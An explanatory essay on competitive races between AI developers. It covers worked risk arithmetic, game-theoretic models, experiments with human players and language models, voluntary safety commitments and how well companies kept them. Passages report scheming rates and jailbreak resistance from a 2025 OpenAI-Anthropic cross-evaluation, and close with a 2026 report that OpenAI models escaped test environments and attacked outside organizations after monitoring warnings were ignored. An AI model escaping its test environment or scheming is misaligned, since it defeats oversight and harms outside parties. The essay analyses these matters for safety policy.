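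Some simple arithmetic shows how much depends on the route. The numbers are illustrative, not estimates of any real company's risk.

Suppose two developers are racing and only the winner's AI matters. The leader has a 70 percent chance of winning, and its AI would carry a 10 percent risk of catastrophe. The rival has a 30 percent chance of winning, and its AI would carry a 40 percent risk. The total risk is 0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 40% = 19%.

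Now suppose the leader finds a precaution that halves its own risk to 5 percent. If the precaution doesn't slow it down, total risk falls to 0.7 × 5% + 0.3 × 40% = 15.5%. If the precaution lowers the leader's chance of winning from 70 to 60 percent, total risk is 0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 40% = 19%, the same as without the precaution.

The result is different if the rival is as careful as the leader was at the start, with a risk of 10 percent:

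| Total risk of catastrophe | Rival's risk is 40% | Rival's risk is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Before the precaution | 19% | 10% |
| Leader halves its risk at no cost in speed | 15.5% | 6.5% |
| Leader halves its risk but loses ten points of winning probability | 19% | 7% |

The precaution without a trade-off is worth 3.5 percentage points against either rival. The precaution with a trade-off is worth 3 points against the careful rival and nothing against the careless one.

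A precaution that slows the leader breaks even when it lowers the leader's chance of winning by p(a − b)/(r − b), where p is that chance before the precaution, a and b are the leader's risk before and after it, and r is the rival's risk. In the example, the break-even reduction is 10 percentage points if the rival's risk is 40 percent, about 23 points if it is 20 percent, and about 5 points if it is 80 percent.

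The formula also explains how the replacement argument can weaken a careful company's standards. The worse the company thinks its rival is, the fewer delays it can justify, even if it cares only about the world's safety.

Next, suppose that both developers finish and that every system must be safe to avoid a catastrophe. If their risks are independent, the chance that both systems are safe is found by multiplying:

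| Chance that both systems are safe | Rival's risk is 40% | Rival's risk is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's risk is 10% | 54% | 81% |
| Leader's risk is 5% | 57% | 85.5% |
| Gain from halving the leader's risk | 3 points | 4.5 points |

As the weakest-link rule implies, the leader's precaution is worth less against the worse rival, even though it costs no speed this time.

If the careless rival then adopts the leader's methods and cuts its risk from 40 to 30 percent, the chance that both systems are safe rises to 0.95 × 0.70 = 66.5 percent, 12.5 points above the original 54 percent. The leader's own improvement accounts for 3 of those points and the rival's for the other 9.5.

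In the race where only the winner's risk counts, adoption by the rival also makes it worthwhile to take the precaution that lowers the leader's chance of winning. With the rival's risk at 30 percent, the total risk is 0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 30% = 15%, instead of 19 percent. A less careful rival can therefore make a leader's safety work more valuable if the rival is willing to use it.

### Objections to joining the race

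**A careful company speeds up the whole field.** Anthropic's founders arguably did this before they started the company. Anthropic says several of them helped establish the "scaling laws", which predict how much AI improves with more computing power and data, and that the team led the training of GPT-3, an early large language model. Inside Retail describes how Anthropic and OpenAI later pushed each other forward. Around late 2024, Amodei moved researchers to reasoning models after seeing OpenAI's early success with them. After Anthropic released a powerful update to its coding tool in late 2025, OpenAI put more resources into its own. Companies seem to copy each other's profitable capabilities at least as readily as their precautions.

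In the worked example, whether joining reduces the risk depends on how the rival would behave without the careful company. The rival would be certain to win. If it still carried a 40 percent risk, joining would lower the risk to 19 percent. But the 40 percent may partly result from the race. If the rival would take its time without a close competitor and carry a risk of only 15 percent, joining would raise the risk to 19 percent.

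The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who explained his decision to join Anthropic in a 2025 essay, accepts that the company adds to the race. He thinks its useful work probably outweighs this, because a frontier developer is unusually well placed to share evidence of danger, model good testing practices and support regulation. He feels worse when he imagines the AI industry without Anthropic than with it, but says he is less sure than he would like to be that the company does more good than harm. Because he takes the other companies as given, his comparison is more relevant to whether Anthropic should close today than to whether starting it was a good idea.

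**Almost any developer can justify building AI by arguing that someone worse would otherwise do it.** It needs only one rival that it considers more dangerous. Altman made this argument about Google in 2015. By July 2023 Musk was building a competitor to OpenAI, and Hagy (2023) reported that Musk and Altman both believed AI could wipe out humanity and were racing each other to build a safe superintelligence. Each new company founded on this reasoning adds a competitor near the front of the race, where an extra team does the most harm in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

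Some critics argue that if it is wrong to build something with a serious chance of killing everyone, it is still wrong when other people are building it too. Defenders reply that refusing doesn't save anybody if the others continue, and that people should judge the choice by its consequences.

This argument can be correct in some cases, even though many people abuse it. It holds only if the rival would succeed without the careful company, the rival is more dangerous, and the careful company displaces the rival instead of just adding to the competition. A developer that believes the argument should also welcome a rule that slows everyone equally, because it would remove the reason for racing. Askell and Carlsmith come close to admitting this when they write that a wiser and better coordinated civilization would probably develop AI with more caution and less commercial pressure.

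Amodei also has other reasons to continue. He thinks a pause is infeasible and undesirable, partly because AI's benefits are so great and partly because he believes it can be built safely. Those two reasons would remain even if every rival were careful. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe safe AI was impossible, which fits what the company wrote about the pessimistic scenario in 2023.

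**Companies are poor judges of their own integrity.** In the worked example, the leader believes that its own risk is 10 percent and its rival's is 40 percent, so it sees no benefit in a precaution that lowers its chance of winning by ten percentage points. If the true figure is 25 percent for both, the same precaution would halve the leader's risk to 12.5 percent and cut the total risk from 25 to 17.5 percent. The leader would reject it because it underestimated its own risk and overestimated its rival's.

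The rival can make the same mistake. If it has a 30 percent chance of winning and believes that its own risk is 10 percent and the leader's is 40 percent, then a precaution that halves its risk but lowers its chance of winning to 20 percent appears to raise the total risk from 31 to 33 percent. The rival would skip the precaution because it believed that doing so made the world safer.

The usual reply is that outsiders can check a company's claims, and such checks do help. In 2023 Anthropic planned to let an independent organization evaluate its models' capabilities and safety. The comparisons of companies made in 2025 and 2026 are better evidence than any founder's opinion. But the replacement argument also requires a company's rivals to be worse, which a check on that company alone can't show. Good intentions at the start are also weak evidence of later behavior. OpenAI began as a nonprofit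 free from financial obligations, and seven years later its staff were rushing to release a product in two weeks.

**The people who make the argument gain money and staff from it.** In *Anthropic - Core Views on AI Safety*, a set of notes on Anthropic's essay, Matuschak found the essay unpersuasive largely because it didn't discuss anyone's incentives. Matuschak argued that the founders, funders and employees all stand to gain from going faster, so a claim that they will resist needs a long defense. Matuschak also asked why other developers would take any notice of Anthropic's published safety work. Most of the benefit in the worked example came from that step.

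Several of the argument's best-known defenders have personal ties to Anthropic. Karnofsky is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, and he and Carlsmith both later went to work there. Askell and Carlsmith describe commercial success as central to Anthropic's mission because it pays for frontier research and gives the company more influence over policy and industry norms. They may be right, but almost any profitable decision can be defended as good for safety on those grounds.

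Carlsmith discusses these pressures more openly than most. He worries that Anthropic already employs too many of the people who work on AI safety, which could encourage groupthink and make them less willing to criticize the company. He also worries that his colleagues and company shares could distort his views. Anthropic agreed that he could write without its approval about anything except his work there, and he planned to manage his finances so that he could afford to leave or see the shares lose value.

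Precautions like these protect one person's judgment better than they protect a company's. An argument can be sound even if the people making it profit from it, but their conviction is then weak evidence. The parts of the argument that outsiders can check count for more, especially whether less careful developers have adopted the leader's methods.

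## From 2019: finding out when competition reduces safety

In the 2013 model, every precaution slowed a developer down, so racing could only make developers less careful. Later researchers asked when racing has this effect.

Askell and colleagues, all at OpenAI when they wrote their 2019 paper, gave further reasons why AI developers face less pressure from markets and regulators to make safe products than other companies do. Buyers can't inspect a neural network for hidden faults, and its developer may miss them too. A company can also often move abroad to escape strict rules.

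### How much trust cooperation needs

Where outside pressure is weak, companies depend more on one another's restraint. Askell and colleagues wrote down when restraint makes sense for a company. If p is the chance that its rival will hold back, the company should hold back too when:

p × a + (1 − p) × b > p × c + (1 − p) × d

Here, a is the company's payoff if both hold back, b if it holds back alone, c if it races alone and d if both race. In the assurance game described earlier, these payoffs are 4, 1, 3 and 2, so p has to be above 50 percent. A fine that reduces the payoff from racing by half a point, whether one company races or both do, lowers the threshold to 25 percent. If the payoff from racing alone is 3.5 instead of 3, the threshold rises to 67 percent. A close rival can raise the payoff from racing alone, because a small gain in speed is then more likely to decide who leads.

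A less careful rival makes cooperation harder. If the rival underestimates the danger, it sees less reason to hold back, so the careful company expects less restraint from it. The careful company also expects more harm if the rival gets ahead, so it needs more trust in the rival to cooperate.

Askell and colleagues point out that companies can agree on safety standards and still compete on everything else. They compare two American industry programs. The nuclear industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations inspects plants and spreads good practice, and observers generally consider it more successful than Responsible Care, a similar program in the chemical industry. One possible reason is that the institute has an agreement with a government regulator that can monitor the program and impose penalties.

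### When safety research makes a race more dangerous

Suppose a leader develops a better safety method and gives it to everyone. In the worked example about two companies, the rival's risk fell from 40 to 30 percent when it adopted the leader's methods, but this assumed that the rival would otherwise behave as before. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) showed why risk compensation might change the rival's behavior. A competitor may respond to a safer technology by using a more dangerous version of it, just as a driver with better brakes may drive faster.

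In their model, two states compete to gain a decisive advantage from a new technology such as an AI weapon. Each state has one of three levels of knowledge. In every round it can wait, use the most capable version it knows how to build, or use a less capable version it understands better. The most capable version gives a state a better chance of winning but carries a higher risk of a disaster that would hurt both states. If a round ends without a winner or a disaster, each state has a chance of reaching the next level of knowledge. A state that reaches the third level can win without any risk.

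A disaster reduces each state's utility by 1, and losing the race reduces it by e, the enmity between the states. A safety improvement makes each use of the most capable version less likely to end in disaster, but it also makes states more willing to use that version. If one state becomes more willing to use it, the other has more reason to use it first.

In one of their examples, enmity is 0.3, one state starts a level ahead, and the leader's less capable version carries a 5 percent risk. Stafford and colleagues found that behavior changes when the risk of the most capable version crosses about 17 percent and about 20 percent. Their formulas give these results, assuming the states settle on the safest stable pattern of behavior:

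| Risk each time a state uses its most capable version | What the states do | Total risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | Both wait, and use the less capable version if the second state catches up | 4% |
| 18% | The leader uses the less capable version while the other waits, and both use the most capable one if the second state catches up | 9% |
| 15% | Both use their most capable version immediately | 16% |
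| 10% | The same | 11% |
| Just above 5% | The same | 5% |

Research that cut the risk of the most capable version from 25 to 15 percent would therefore roughly quadruple the total risk. Even cutting it to just above 5 percent would leave the total slightly higher than it was when the danger kept both states from using the technology.

The result reverses when the states are bitter enemies. If enmity is 0.6 and nothing else changes, both states already use their most capable version when it carries a 25 percent risk. The same improvement then cuts the total risk from 27 to 16 percent, because the states can't respond by becoming less cautious.

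This partly supports the claim that less careful rivals make a leader's safety work more valuable. Publishing a safety method does the most good if the rival would have used the dangerous technology anyway, but it can do harm if fear of an accident was holding the rival back. A leader therefore needs to know whether its rival is reckless or only sounds hostile, which may be hard to judge from outside.

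Stafford and colleagues suggest that it is sometimes better to share a safety method only once it substantially reduces the risk, though they don't conclude that researchers should keep safety work secret. Researchers could also make a less powerful version of a technology safer, so that states have a good substitute for the dangerous one. Their example is fully autonomous weapons, which major powers have held back from using partly because they fear terrible mistakes. A modest safety improvement might persuade governments to deploy such weapons while large risks remain.

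In the same model, close races aren't always the most dangerous. When enmity is high and even immature technology has a good chance of working, a state that is behind may gamble on it. If that state catches up, it can get the same performance from a version of the technology that it understands better, so the total risk falls. When enmity is moderate, or the state is too far behind to have much chance, it waits, and catching up makes the race more dangerous. A leader that extends its lead over a hostile and capable rival may therefore provoke that rival to gamble, unless the lead becomes so long that the rival gives up.

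### Who should get cheap computing power

Outsiders can also change a race by helping one competitor. In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) studied the price of computing power, which developers can use to improve performance or safety. A government could lower the price with a subsidy, and cloud companies already offer selected developers special terms.

In the model, performance scales with the compute a developer spends on it, with exponent β. Safety scales with the compute spent on safety, with exponent α, but falls as performance rises. The safety tax, θ, is the approximate percentage by which a 1 percent rise in performance lowers safety unless the developer spends more on safety. If a developer doubles the compute it spends on each, its safety is multiplied by 2 to the power α − θβ.

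Safety here means the odds against a disaster, so a value of 9 means a 90 percent chance of avoiding one. If α and β are both 0.5 and θ is 1.5, doubling all spending lowers that chance from 90 to about 88 percent. If θ is 0.5 instead, the same doubling raises it to about 91 percent. Jensen and colleagues found that between identical competitors, cheaper compute reduces safety whenever θ is greater than α/β. Whether cheaper compute makes AI safer therefore depends on how quickly the work of making a system safe grows with its performance.

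Subsidizing only one developer's compute can improve safety if the subsidy is large enough. Its competitors then have almost no chance of winning, so it can spend the subsidized compute on safety instead of speed. But this assumes that the developer wants only to win a fixed prize. If it also values more powerful AI for its own sake, it may keep pushing performance. Smaller subsidies can reduce safety, even when they go to the more careful developer.

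The results depend on what "careful" means. Jensen and colleagues first considered a developer that thinks safety is harder to achieve than its rival does. If only the winner can cause a disaster and the two disagree enough, helping the more worried developer is safer than helping its rival. This may not be true if they disagree only a little, and it isn't reliably true when every developer can cause a disaster.

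Jensen and colleagues also considered a developer that would suffer more from a disaster than its rival. It was often safer to subsidize the less worried rival. Helping the worried developer pushed the rival to cut corners. Helping the rival eased that pressure, and the worried developer then gave up less safety to keep up. They found these patterns by calculating the outcome for many combinations of numbers, so they are not general proofs, but they still count against always giving every advantage to the developer with the best intentions.

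### Sharing technology in return for restraint

A leader could also offer its rival something in return for leaving the dangerous part of the race. In Stafford and Trager's draft *The IAEA Solution* (2022), the leading state shares some discoveries with the lagging state, which agrees in exchange not to pursue a particular technology. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries use nuclear power peacefully. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, most countries promised not to seek nuclear weapons and gained access to civilian nuclear technology.

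Neither side could trust a deal in which the leader paid the rival to stop racing. If the leader paid in one lump sum, the rival could take the money and keep racing. If it paid in installments, it would lose its reason to pay once it was far enough ahead, and the rival would foresee this and refuse. Sharing knowledge keeps the rival close enough to start racing again if the leader breaks its promise, which gives the leader a continuing reason to honor that promise.

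When both the final prize and the smaller advances along the way are valuable, whether the two sides make a deal depends on the size of the lead. The rival must be close enough to make the leader want a deal, but if the two are almost level, the rival may do better by racing. Stafford and Trager found that a deal could survive some uncertainty about whether each side was complying.

The nuclear comparison offers some encouragement. About 40 countries could develop nuclear weapons, but only nine have. Stafford and Trager argue that civilian nuclear assistance helped persuade countries such as Egypt and Ukraine to forgo them, though they acknowledge that American security guarantees to allies also mattered. Critics worry that this assistance has also spread weapons technology. The danger could be greater in AI, where a discovery that improves medical research may also improve a weapon. The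 leader must also be able to check that a rival is keeping its promise of restraint, which is hardest with the rivals that cause the most concern.

The proposal reverses OpenAI's 2018 promise, because here the leader helps the competitor that is behind.

### A race game with human players

These models assume that decision-makers calculate their interests correctly. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, by Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han, tested how people actually behave. They recruited 471 people online, and 340 completed the experiment. Each played against one other person in a race between two technology companies.

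In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a player forward one step, and Unsafe one and a half. Safe earned 1 point if the other player also chose Safe and 0.6 if the other chose Unsafe. Unsafe earned 2.4 points against Safe and 2 against Unsafe. The game lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last, for an average of nine rounds. The player ahead at the end won 100 points, and tied players split the prize.

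The winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback rose in proportion to how often the winner had chosen Unsafe, starting from zero for a player who always chose Safe. For a player who always chose Unsafe, it was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

The rules imply the following average scores if each player makes the same choice throughout a nine-round game:

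| Player's choice and rival's choice | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe against Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Unsafe against Safe | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| Safe against Unsafe | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Unsafe against Unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |

With a maximum risk of 10 percent, Unsafe gives a higher payoff whatever the rival does. At 60 and 90 percent, a player who has to stick to one choice does best by matching the rival, as in an assurance game. Real players, however, could switch between rounds.

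Domingos and Han had predicted that people would choose Unsafe less often at 90 percent than at 60 percent, but the two groups behaved almost identically. People in the 10 percent group, which the researchers added later, chose Unsafe more often. A separate test of how much each person liked gambling didn't predict how they played.

The rival's last move predicted a player's choice much better. The odds that a player would choose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. This also gives some hope for a race to the top, because a safe move by one player made a safe move by the other more likely.

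The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players chose Safe, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about a quarter lower for each extra step of lead, but this result was statistically significant only when the analysis controlled for each player's first move. After a round in which a player chose Unsafe and the rival chose Safe, players who were further ahead chose Unsafe slightly more often. Domingos and Han looked for these patterns only after their original predictions had failed, and they warn against treating the patterns as proof of cause and effect.

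The rules also gave players who were behind a reason to choose Unsafe. Only a winner or a player who tied could suffer a setback, although in the real world a company in second place can still cause a disaster. A player who expected to lose could therefore choose Unsafe, earn more points and face no penalty.

The game also leaves out the hazard externality, since a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, so it can't show how people would weigh their own gain against danger to everyone else. The players also didn't have years to build a reputation. The experiment is useful mainly as evidence that people may copy a rival's risks even when those risks are bad for themselves. If executives react similarly, letting them see a rival's real precautions could matter as much as warning them about the danger.

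### Language models in the same game

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues, August 2026) compared the human players with seven language models playing the same game, using 60 records of play from each model. The table shows how often each chose Unsafe in the first five rounds.

| Player | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
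| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| Humans | 56% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 73% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 83% |

The seventh model, Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite, fell between the other two Gemini models. GPT-5.4-nano came close to the human average, but its choices depended much less on the rival's last move than human players' choices did. Human players also varied far more among themselves than most models did.

These figures are not a reliable way to rank companies' safety. Telling a model to act as a risk-seeking executive instead of a cautious one raised its rate of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points. Several of the models were also small, inexpensive versions, not their developers' best.

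Pham and colleagues also tested whether a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, could follow the game. It correctly answered 97 percent of questions about the rules but only 22 percent of those about how a move would change the state of the race. A model can therefore make choices that look sensible without understanding their consequences. The seven models in the comparison didn't take this test, so it is uncertain how well they understood the game.

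Adding competitors had no consistent effect on how often the models chose Unsafe. GPT-5-nano chose it 16 percent of the time with three players, 27 percent with four and 22 percent with five, while GPT-5.4-nano stayed between 83 and 87 percent. The payoffs and instructions also changed with the number of players, so these figures are weak evidence about whether more competitors make a race more dangerous.

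### Evidence from laboratories and garages

Evidence about real competition is better in fields where researchers can measure quality. In *Race to the Bottom* (2025), the economists Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein studied structural biologists, who work out the shapes of proteins and usually get most of the credit only if they publish first. A public database records objective measures of each structure's quality. Hill and Stein found that the most promising projects attracted more competition, and scientists finished them faster but did lower-quality work. The pattern was weaker among scientists whose jobs depended less on publishing first, which suggests that racing caused at least part of the drop in quality.

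Vehicle emission tests show a different problem. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analyzed 28 million tests at more than 11,000 facilities. Facilities with more competitors passed vehicles more often and were more likely to lose a customer whose vehicle they failed. Drivers wanted a pass, while the pollution allowed by lenient tests harmed everyone who breathed the air.

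Both cases are closer to business life than a laboratory game is, but neither involves a danger that could destroy the competitors. The biologists cut quality because speed brought credit, and the garages did so because their customers wanted leniency. An AI company could face both pressures. It might shorten its tests to release a model first, and it might weaken safeguards because customers dislike having their requests refused.

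### When buyers reward safety

Competition can also make products safer. Few people would buy a self-driving car that was fast but often crashed, so its maker can't gain much by neglecting safety. Jensen and colleagues use this example for a technology with little or no safety tax. The example works because buyers can notice the danger and suffer from it themselves.

Many AI products are services that one company builds on another company's model. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, analyzed how this splits the incentive to invest in safety between the two companies. In one example, several travel agencies use the same language model to answer customers. If one agency's chatbot gives bad legal advice about a canceled booking, that agency's reputation suffers. The agency can do extra safety training itself or pay for a model that the developer has already made safer.

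In Tsoy's model, the maker first decides how much to invest in safety and then bargains with each company over a fee. The companies also invest in safety themselves and compete for customers. More safety training reduces accidents, which lowers a company's costs and helps it take sales from its rivals. The companies generally spend more on safety than would maximize the whole industry's profit, because each ignores the sales its rivals lose.

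The maker has the opposite problem, because its safety work helps every company that uses the model, but it captures only part of the benefit when it bargains over fees. Suppose extra training costs the maker $6 million and saves its customers $10 million. If the maker can recover only half the savings through higher fees, it loses $1 million by doing the work, even though the industry as a whole would gain $4 million.

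This matters because a frontier developer is usually the maker. Its customers may work carefully on the failures they can see, while problems in the underlying model get too little attention. Tsoy's analysis covers everyday failures such as toxic language and bad advice, and deliberately excludes catastrophic risks. Customers have even less reason to pay for protection against a disaster that would mostly harm other people, so it would be wrong to expect the same market pressure there.

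Tsoy found that minimum safety standards, whether for the maker of an AI model or the companies using it, led to more investment. Strict standards also reduced profits, which could slow the use of AI or drive the maker out of the market.

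## 2023 to mid-2026: joint safety promises under commercial pressure

In the eighteen months after ChatGPT's release, the companies competing hardest for customers also made safety promises together. Nobody could fine them for breaking the promises, which could affect their behavior only through reputation, mutual trust and the fear of stricter rules. What the companies did next is real-world evidence about whether rivals hold back after telling one another that they will.

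### What the companies promised

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight commitments at the White House's request. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. They promised to test models for dangerous abilities before release, share information about risks with governments and one another, and protect the weights of unreleased models. They also agreed to reward outsiders who reported flaws, help people recognize AI-generated content, and publish what their models could and couldn't do. The last two commitments were to research AI's effects on society and to work on problems such as climate change. All eight were meant to last until laws addressed the same issues.

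*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a change in which models the promises covered. The July version applied only to models more powerful than any then available, including GPT-4, so a company that was behind could catch up with GPT-4 without doing any of the promised testing. The September version applied to any model more powerful than the company's own best, which made more sense for companies behind the frontier.

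Days after the July announcement, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety research and sharing good practice. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. The forum gave its members a place to exchange the information they had promised to share, but it did not limit how fast they could develop AI.

Sixteen companies signed the more demanding Seoul commitments in May 2024, at a summit hosted by the United Kingdom and South Korea, and the number later grew to 20. Each company promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in February 2025. The framework had to define the level of risk the company would consider intolerable and explain how it would stay below that level. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), the signatories also agreed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all"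 if they couldn't bring the risk below the threshold.

Formally, this was a promise to stop racing in an emergency, whatever competitors did, but each company set its own thresholds and judged whether it had crossed them.

### How well they kept the promises

Wang and colleagues divided the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had a program for detecting insider threats. They looked for answers in documents that each company had published by the end of 2024, and ignored leaks and news reports. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the 12 frameworks that companies published after the Seoul summit against 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

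| | White House commitments | Safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| Study | Wang and colleagues | Stelling and colleagues |
| Companies scored | 16 | 12 |
| What earned points | Published evidence of keeping a promise | The content of the promises |
| Highest score | 83% (OpenAI) | 34% (Anthropic) |
| Middle score | 53% (average) | 18% (median) |
| Lowest score | 13% (Apple) | 8% (Cohere) |

The two sets of scores aren't comparable, because the first measures companies against their own loosely worded promises, while the second measures those promises against a demanding standard that the researchers' organization, SaferAI, helped design.

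Companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17 percent, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. This matters because, as Karnofsky warned, a thief may be much less careful with a model than its builder. But the scores may be too harsh, because companies hadn't promised to publish their security measures and have good reasons to keep some secret. A zero means only that the researchers found no adequate public evidence.

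The six members of the Frontier Model Forum got the six highest scores, all of at least 60 percent. Membership may have encouraged better practice. But all six had also signed the commitments in the first round, and they were among the largest AI developers, so they may have scored well because they had more staff to do the work and write it up. Wang and colleagues couldn't show what the companies would have done without the commitments. A company that already tested its models for dangerous abilities could score points without changing anything.

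Compliance with the Seoul commitments was patchy at first. In February 2025 the Midas Project, a campaign group that monitors AI companies, found that most of the original 16 signatories had failed its strict test, which required them to meet every part of the commitments. *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025), the group's press release in Journal of Cyber Policy, named Meta, xAI and Mistral among those that failed. By late 2025 eight of the 20 signatories had still published no framework, including all three Chinese companies named in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*.

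Publishing a framework also didn't commit a company to much. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies avoided committing to pause development, using phrases such as "may consider". Nine of the 12 companies scored zero on looking for kinds of risk they hadn't already listed. The median score for measures against losing control of an AI was 6 percent. Seven companies scored zero on internal audit, which other dangerous industries use to stop commercial pressure from overriding safety.

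A company that adopted the best provision any of the 12 had written for each criterion would have scored 54 percent, three times the median. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the best provision came from a company outside the five that Stelling and colleagues counted as frontier developers. The leaders may have something to learn from the others, or companies with less powerful models may write ambitious rules because they don't expect to need them soon.

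Some promises became weaker. In its draft framework of February 2025, xAI committed to outside testing of its safeguards, but it dropped this commitment in the August version. Google DeepMind's second framework set one threshold at AI that could, for example, double the 2020–2024 rate of progress in AI research. The third referred only to "substantially accelerating" progress compared with historical rates, which is harder for an outsider to check. Stelling and colleagues note that companies might have good reasons for such changes and might have become more careful in practice, but neither company published an explanation that would let outsiders judge whether this was so.

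In their 2026 safety report, Bengio and colleagues likewise found little evidence about how well voluntary measures work. Researchers can count and grade the published documents, but they can't see how often a framework made a company delay a model, or what happened when an employee invoked it. A California law now allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework. The fines give companies more reason to keep their published promises, but also a reason to write vaguer ones.

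### Two rivals test each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran safety tests on the other's models. OpenAI (2025) described this as the first major exercise of its kind between AI companies. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 and compared them with the four models that powered ChatGPT at the time. Both companies relaxed some external safeguards that would have interfered with the tests.

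Neither company's models came out clearly ahead. In OpenAI's tests:

- The Claude models were the best at obeying a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them, slightly ahead of OpenAI's o3.
- The Claude models were worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training.
- The Claude models declined to answer as many as 70 percent of the questions in tests of factual accuracy. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini declined less often but made more false statements.
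- o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 had the lowest overall rates of scheming, meaning deceptive behavior in pursuit of a hidden aim.

Anthropic's results were also mixed. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models*, Anthropic judged o3 and o4-mini to be at least as well aligned overall as its own models. It found more worrying behavior in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, especially when users asked for help with something harmful.

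OpenAI cautioned against drawing strong conclusions from the comparison. Some of its tests replayed conversations that people had designed to defeat OpenAI's own models, so those tests may have been easier for the Claude models. Each company also knew its own models better than the other's.

Even so, each company published evidence that its competitor was doing better in some respects, which makes it harder for either to assume that its rival is the less careful one. Competitors are also useful examiners because they have the expertise to find faults and little reason to hide them.

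SQ Magazine reported that the exercise went ahead even though Anthropic had restricted OpenAI's access to Claude for breaking its terms of service.

But the two companies gave up very little by cooperating in this way. All the models were already public, so neither company delayed a release or lost any of its lead, and OpenAI had launched GPT-5 by the time the results appeared. Askell and colleagues listed several conditions for cooperation, including that a company should lose little if it cooperates alone, and this case easily met that one. A much harder test would be for a company to let its rival examine an unreleased model and agree to hold that model back if the rival found a serious problem.

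### Whether competition wore safety down

The three best-known cases all concern OpenAI. That may reflect how many of its employees have spoken to reporters as much as how it compares with its rivals.

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. It pledged to give the team, over four years, a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then. In May 2024 the team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left, and OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune then reported, citing about half a dozen unnamed people, that the team had never received close to a fifth and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests.

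Altman agreed with Leike that OpenAI had much more to do and said it was committed to doing it. OpenAI said it would spread the team's work across its other research groups.

Competition probably played a part, because OpenAI could use the same chips to train and run products. OpenAI also hadn't explained how it would calculate the fifth or how much the team would get each year, so it could provide very little at first without clearly breaking its word. Sutskever's team may have lost influence too when Altman returned as chief executive in November 2023, a few days after Sutskever voted to remove him. Only OpenAI's records of how it allocated chips could show how much each cause contributed.

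The second case is OpenAI's testing time. OpenAI says it spent more than six months making GPT-4 safer before releasing it in March 2023. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing eight people familiar with the process, that OpenAI was giving some staff and outside groups only days to test its newest models. The sources blamed pressure to release models quickly and keep ahead of competitors. One person who had tested GPT-4 said testers found some of its dangerous capabilities only after two months.

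OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly by automating it, and that it still tested thoroughly for catastrophic risks. The efficiency claim is plausible for tests that a computer can run and grade, but less convincing for dangers that people discover only by exploring a model for weeks. OpenAI had also begun to release models more often, so each one may have needed less testing because it differed less from the one before. No company has published the hours it spent testing each model, so outsiders can't check whether testing became more efficient or companies just did less of it.

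The timing fits the 2013 race model. OpenAI spent six months on GPT-4 when it had a comfortable lead, and the reports of rushed testing came after its rivals had closed the gap. But OpenAI also hurried to release ChatGPT while it was still testing GPT-4, so it didn't always take its time when it was ahead.

In the third case, The New York Times reported on September 29, 2026, that OpenAI executives had set aside warnings from two employees. Months after those warnings, OpenAI's models had got out of their test environments and attacked outside organizations. The report came out the same day the leading companies signed a voluntary safety accord at the White House. Basu (2026) noted in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that the story broke while Altman was on stage at OpenAI's developer conference.

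The warning is the best-documented part. Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), a reprint of the Times story, says the Times saw emails in which the employees said that OpenAI wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. According to the report, executives answered that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees also said that OpenAI added no security measures afterward, but that claim rests on their word. It is also unclear whether better monitoring would have prevented the attacks.

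*消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a fuller Chinese summary of the report, includes a response from OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri. He said the company took every safety concern seriously and had internal channels for reporting them. He conceded that OpenAI needed to improve faster and said it had slowed some of its AI development. The summary doesn't include an answer from OpenAI to the claim about the two employees.

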